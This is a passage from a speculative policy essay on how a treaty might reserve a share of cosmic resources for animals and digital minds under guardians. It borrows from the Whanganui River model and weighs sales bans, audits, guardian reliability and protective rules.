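Both versions face an obstacle that the Whanganui River did not. New Zealand's Parliament could give parts of the riverbed to the river because the Crown owned them. No country owns the Moon, so no parliament can transfer ownership to it, and governments would have to agree on a treaty. Völkerrechtsblog's *Nothing New on the Moon?* (2026) predicts that governments will not consider rights of this kind. It also notes that the deep seabed treaty is the only one based on common heritage that creates a body meant to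 act as trustee for humanity.

If the Moon owned itself, animals and AI systems would not benefit. Each moon or asteroid that owned itself would leave one fewer to divide, and if it had a right to remain unaltered, nobody could use its resources for other claimants.

### A share for animals

In the other use of the river model, the stars have no rights, and a guardian holds some of them for a claimant that cannot act. Bostrom and Shulman come closest to supporting this. They point out that existing AI systems generally cannot argue for their own interests and "would depend on human advocates", as infants and most animals do. They want the largest AI organisations to name someone to represent digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom also want institutions that could protect humans and animals indefinitely, even after AI systems outnumbered them.

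Neither work proposes that a guardian hold a share. The steps that follow are extrapolations from the river cases and are not based on any published proposal.

Suppose a treaty sets aside 0.01 per cent of the endowment, or about 2 million galaxies, for nonhuman animals. Humans get the same fraction in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The treaty has to define the claimant first, because any division needs what *On Environmental Justice, Part II* calls "a specified set of claimants". Giving every individual an equal share would send most of the wealth to the most numerous animals, and among AI systems it would reward copying. The treaty could avoid this by giving animals one fraction as a group and leaving the division within the group to the mandate.

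The treaty would also have to state whether "animals" includes unborn animals, species that have not yet evolved and animals simulated on a computer. If it excluded unborn animals, as the American model law on pet trusts mostly does, the share would have almost no beneficiaries within a few centuries.

The share should be a fraction of the total, as some of Victoria's water entitlements are, because nobody knows the total in advance. If the treaty promised animals a fixed 10¹⁷ stars, they would get 0.025 per cent of the endowment on Arbital's estimate of 4 × 10²⁰ stars, but only 0.005 per cent if there are 2 × 10²¹.

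Location matters as much as size. A galaxy a billion light years away is useless to an elephant, and 0.01 per cent of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Kruger National Park in South Africa. The guardian would therefore serve elephants better by trading distant galaxies for protected habitat on Earth. Owners who care mainly about quantity might accept the trade, for the same reason that *Stratified Utopia* expects people with different values to want different places.

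### Making the share hard to lose

The treaty must then vest the share in the claimant, making it the claimant's legal property. Otherwise the guardians would have nothing to manage, like the guardians of the Ganges. The treaty could also bar them from selling the share, as New Zealand's Parliament barred the sale of the Whanganui's riverbed.

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues for a similar ban on selling shares of space. It criticises *AI 2040*, a scenario whose epilogue lets people buy each other's galaxies, and compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union. Russian citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had control. The proposed ban would also cover long leases and the use of shares as collateral, just as some trusts already stop a beneficiary from giving away future payments.

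The case for banning sales is even stronger for animals than for people, because animals cannot agree to a bad sale. But a complete ban would stop the guardian from trading distant galaxies for habitat. A reasonable compromise is to allow short leases, as on the Whanganui, and require a court's approval for any permanent exchange.

According to the same post, the scenario also discusses handing out 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. Handing them out in stages would help claimants that cannot act, since people might discover in the meantime that fish feel more than they thought, or that some AI systems feel anything at all. If the first settlement had already given everything away, the owners would have to give something up to provide for these claimants.

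### Guardians and their instructions

The river cases are a fairly clear guide to choosing guardians. The treaty should not appoint the industry that wants the stars as a guardian. It should let separate bodies appoint different guardians, and neither side should be able to dismiss them alone. It should also pay the guardians from the share, so that they do not depend on a government they may have to sue.

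The guardians might have to be AI systems, since the job would outlast any human. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, such as one protecting minority rights. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together and check it for hidden flaws. Animals cannot check an AI system, so this safeguard would work for them only if another team looked for flaws on their behalf.

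Earth's animals could not use 2 million galaxies, so their guardian would hold far more wealth than they need, a problem no river guardian has faced. A court that applied the American rule on oversized pet trusts could give almost the entire share to people instead.

To use most of the share for animals, the guardian would have to create more of them, for example by settling wildlife on other planets. People who value wild nature might welcome that, but those who think most wild animals live short lives that end in hunger would see it as a catastrophe, and could point out that no living animal had asked for it. The mandate therefore has to state whether the guardian may create new claimants and what kind of lives they must have. A sensible default would forbid creating them until the people who may revise the mandate have agreed on a standard for those lives.

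### Spending, audits and disputes

Before it creates any new animals, the guardian could lease nearby stars to AI companies and spend the rent on vets, habitat and research into animal suffering. It would have a reason to lease quickly, because a star's energy is lost if nobody collects it, whereas Victoria's Water Holder can often keep unused water in a reservoir. But a guardian that depended on rent from AI companies might hesitate to complain about how they treated animals, so leasing to several unrelated companies would be safer than leasing to one.

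An auditor would have to check both the accounts and the animals, because a guardian could spend every dollar honestly on habitat that made animals miserable. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines everything on a private computer, reports any crime and then erases its memory of the rest. Anyone could read the inspector's code.

Distance limits such checks. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* gives the example of NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, about 6 million light years away. An auditor on Earth who sent a question there would wait about 12 million years for the answer. The expansion of space also limits how many exchanges could take place before the galaxy is permanently out of reach. Auditors would therefore have to travel with the guardians and live near them, which would make it easier for the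 guardians to win them over.

Jannink would settle disputes under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's existing rules for outer space. The treaty should also name someone to break ties between guardians, which the Whanganui statute does not do. If a guardian neglected its duties, anyone could sue on the animals' behalf, as a worshipper can for a deity in India. Only the guardians, however, could spend the animals' money.

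### Guardians over thousands of years

A share of the endowment might have to last for millions of years, far longer than any guardianship has lasted so far. Suppose a guardian has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently abandoning its mandate. The chance that it is still following its mandate after *t* years is 0.999 to the power *t*, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

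A second guardian helps, provided the two fail independently. If each has a 37 per cent chance of still being faithful after 1,000 years, the chance that at least one is faithful is 1 − (1 − 0.37)², or 60 per cent. But if both have to approve any spending, one faithful guardian cannot pay for a vet alone, although it can stop a theft. The chance that both are still faithful is only 14 per cent.

Letting a faithful guardian replace one that has failed is much more effective. If it can always do this before the next year begins, the share is lost only when both guardians fail in the same year, which has a chance of one in a million.

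| Illustrative arrangement | At least one faithful after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 37% | 0.005% |
| Two guardians, no replacement | 60% | 0.009% |
| Two guardians, failed one replaced within the year | 99.9% | 99% |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the faithful guardian notices the failure and wins the dispute, that the replacement is sound, and that the guardians' failures are unrelated. Two guardians appointed by one government could both fail after the same election. Exact copies of an AI system might rarely drift, but they would all share any flaw.

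Nobody knows whether a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of failure is realistic. Te Pou Tupua has existed for nine years, which is too short to tell, because an office with a 5 per cent yearly chance of failure would last that long 63 per cent of the time. On a journey of 6 million years to NGC 300, even a guardian with a one in ten million yearly chance of failure would still be faithful on arrival only 55 per cent of the time.

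Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting the arrangement by filling the future with happy digital minds that want to keep it going. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to design minds to agree, and compare it to genetically engineering children to hold particular views. Minds that never questioned the arrangement would also preserve any mistake the treaty's drafters made about what is good for animals. The calculation covers only the risk that guardians abandon their mandate, and a good treaty would still let somebody revise its terms.

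### Protective rules instead of shares

The main alternative is to give no share to claimants that cannot act and to protect them with rules that bind every owner. An owner could do almost anything with a galaxy except torture animals or create AI systems that suffer. Nobody would need to decide what fraction these claimants should get or how to divide it between wolves and deer. Copying an AI system would not entitle anyone to more resources, and guardians would have no share to steal from.

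Rules also apply to the resources held by other owners, where most of the danger is. Suppose animals own 0.01 per cent of the endowment. If the other owners used just 1 per cent of the rest in ways that made animals suffer, that would be about 100 times the animals' whole share, more than a well-run refuge could make up for.

The difficulty is enforcement because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, someone could secretly create and mistreat digital minds inside a private computer. They think society may need something like child protection services for such minds. Inspectors would need access to every owner's machines, including those in distant galaxies, and like guardians, they could drift from their mandate. But one corrupt inspector would expose only the beings in one territory to mistreatment, while a corrupt guardian could lose the whole share.

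A second weakness of rules is that owners can obey them and still leave no room for animals. If every owner preferred a world without elephants, elephants could die out without anyone being cruel to them. A share prevents this by guaranteeing them somewhere to live.

Owners might also pay for animals voluntarily. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people who share some moral goals can gain by agreeing to fund them together. Suppose each owner values a dollar spent on animals as much as a cent spent on their own projects. Nobody would pay alone. But if 1,000 owners agree to give a dollar each, each gets what they consider ten dollars' worth of good. With only 50 owners, each would get 50 cents' worth and the deal would fail, which is one reason Forethought wants power to be widely distributed. Such a deal protects animals only as long as enough owners care about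 them.

Rules that bind everyone would probably prevent more suffering than a share of cosmic resources would. A small share, far less than 2 million galaxies, would still be useful alongside those rules, because inspectors and lawyers need funding that the owners they investigate cannot cut off.
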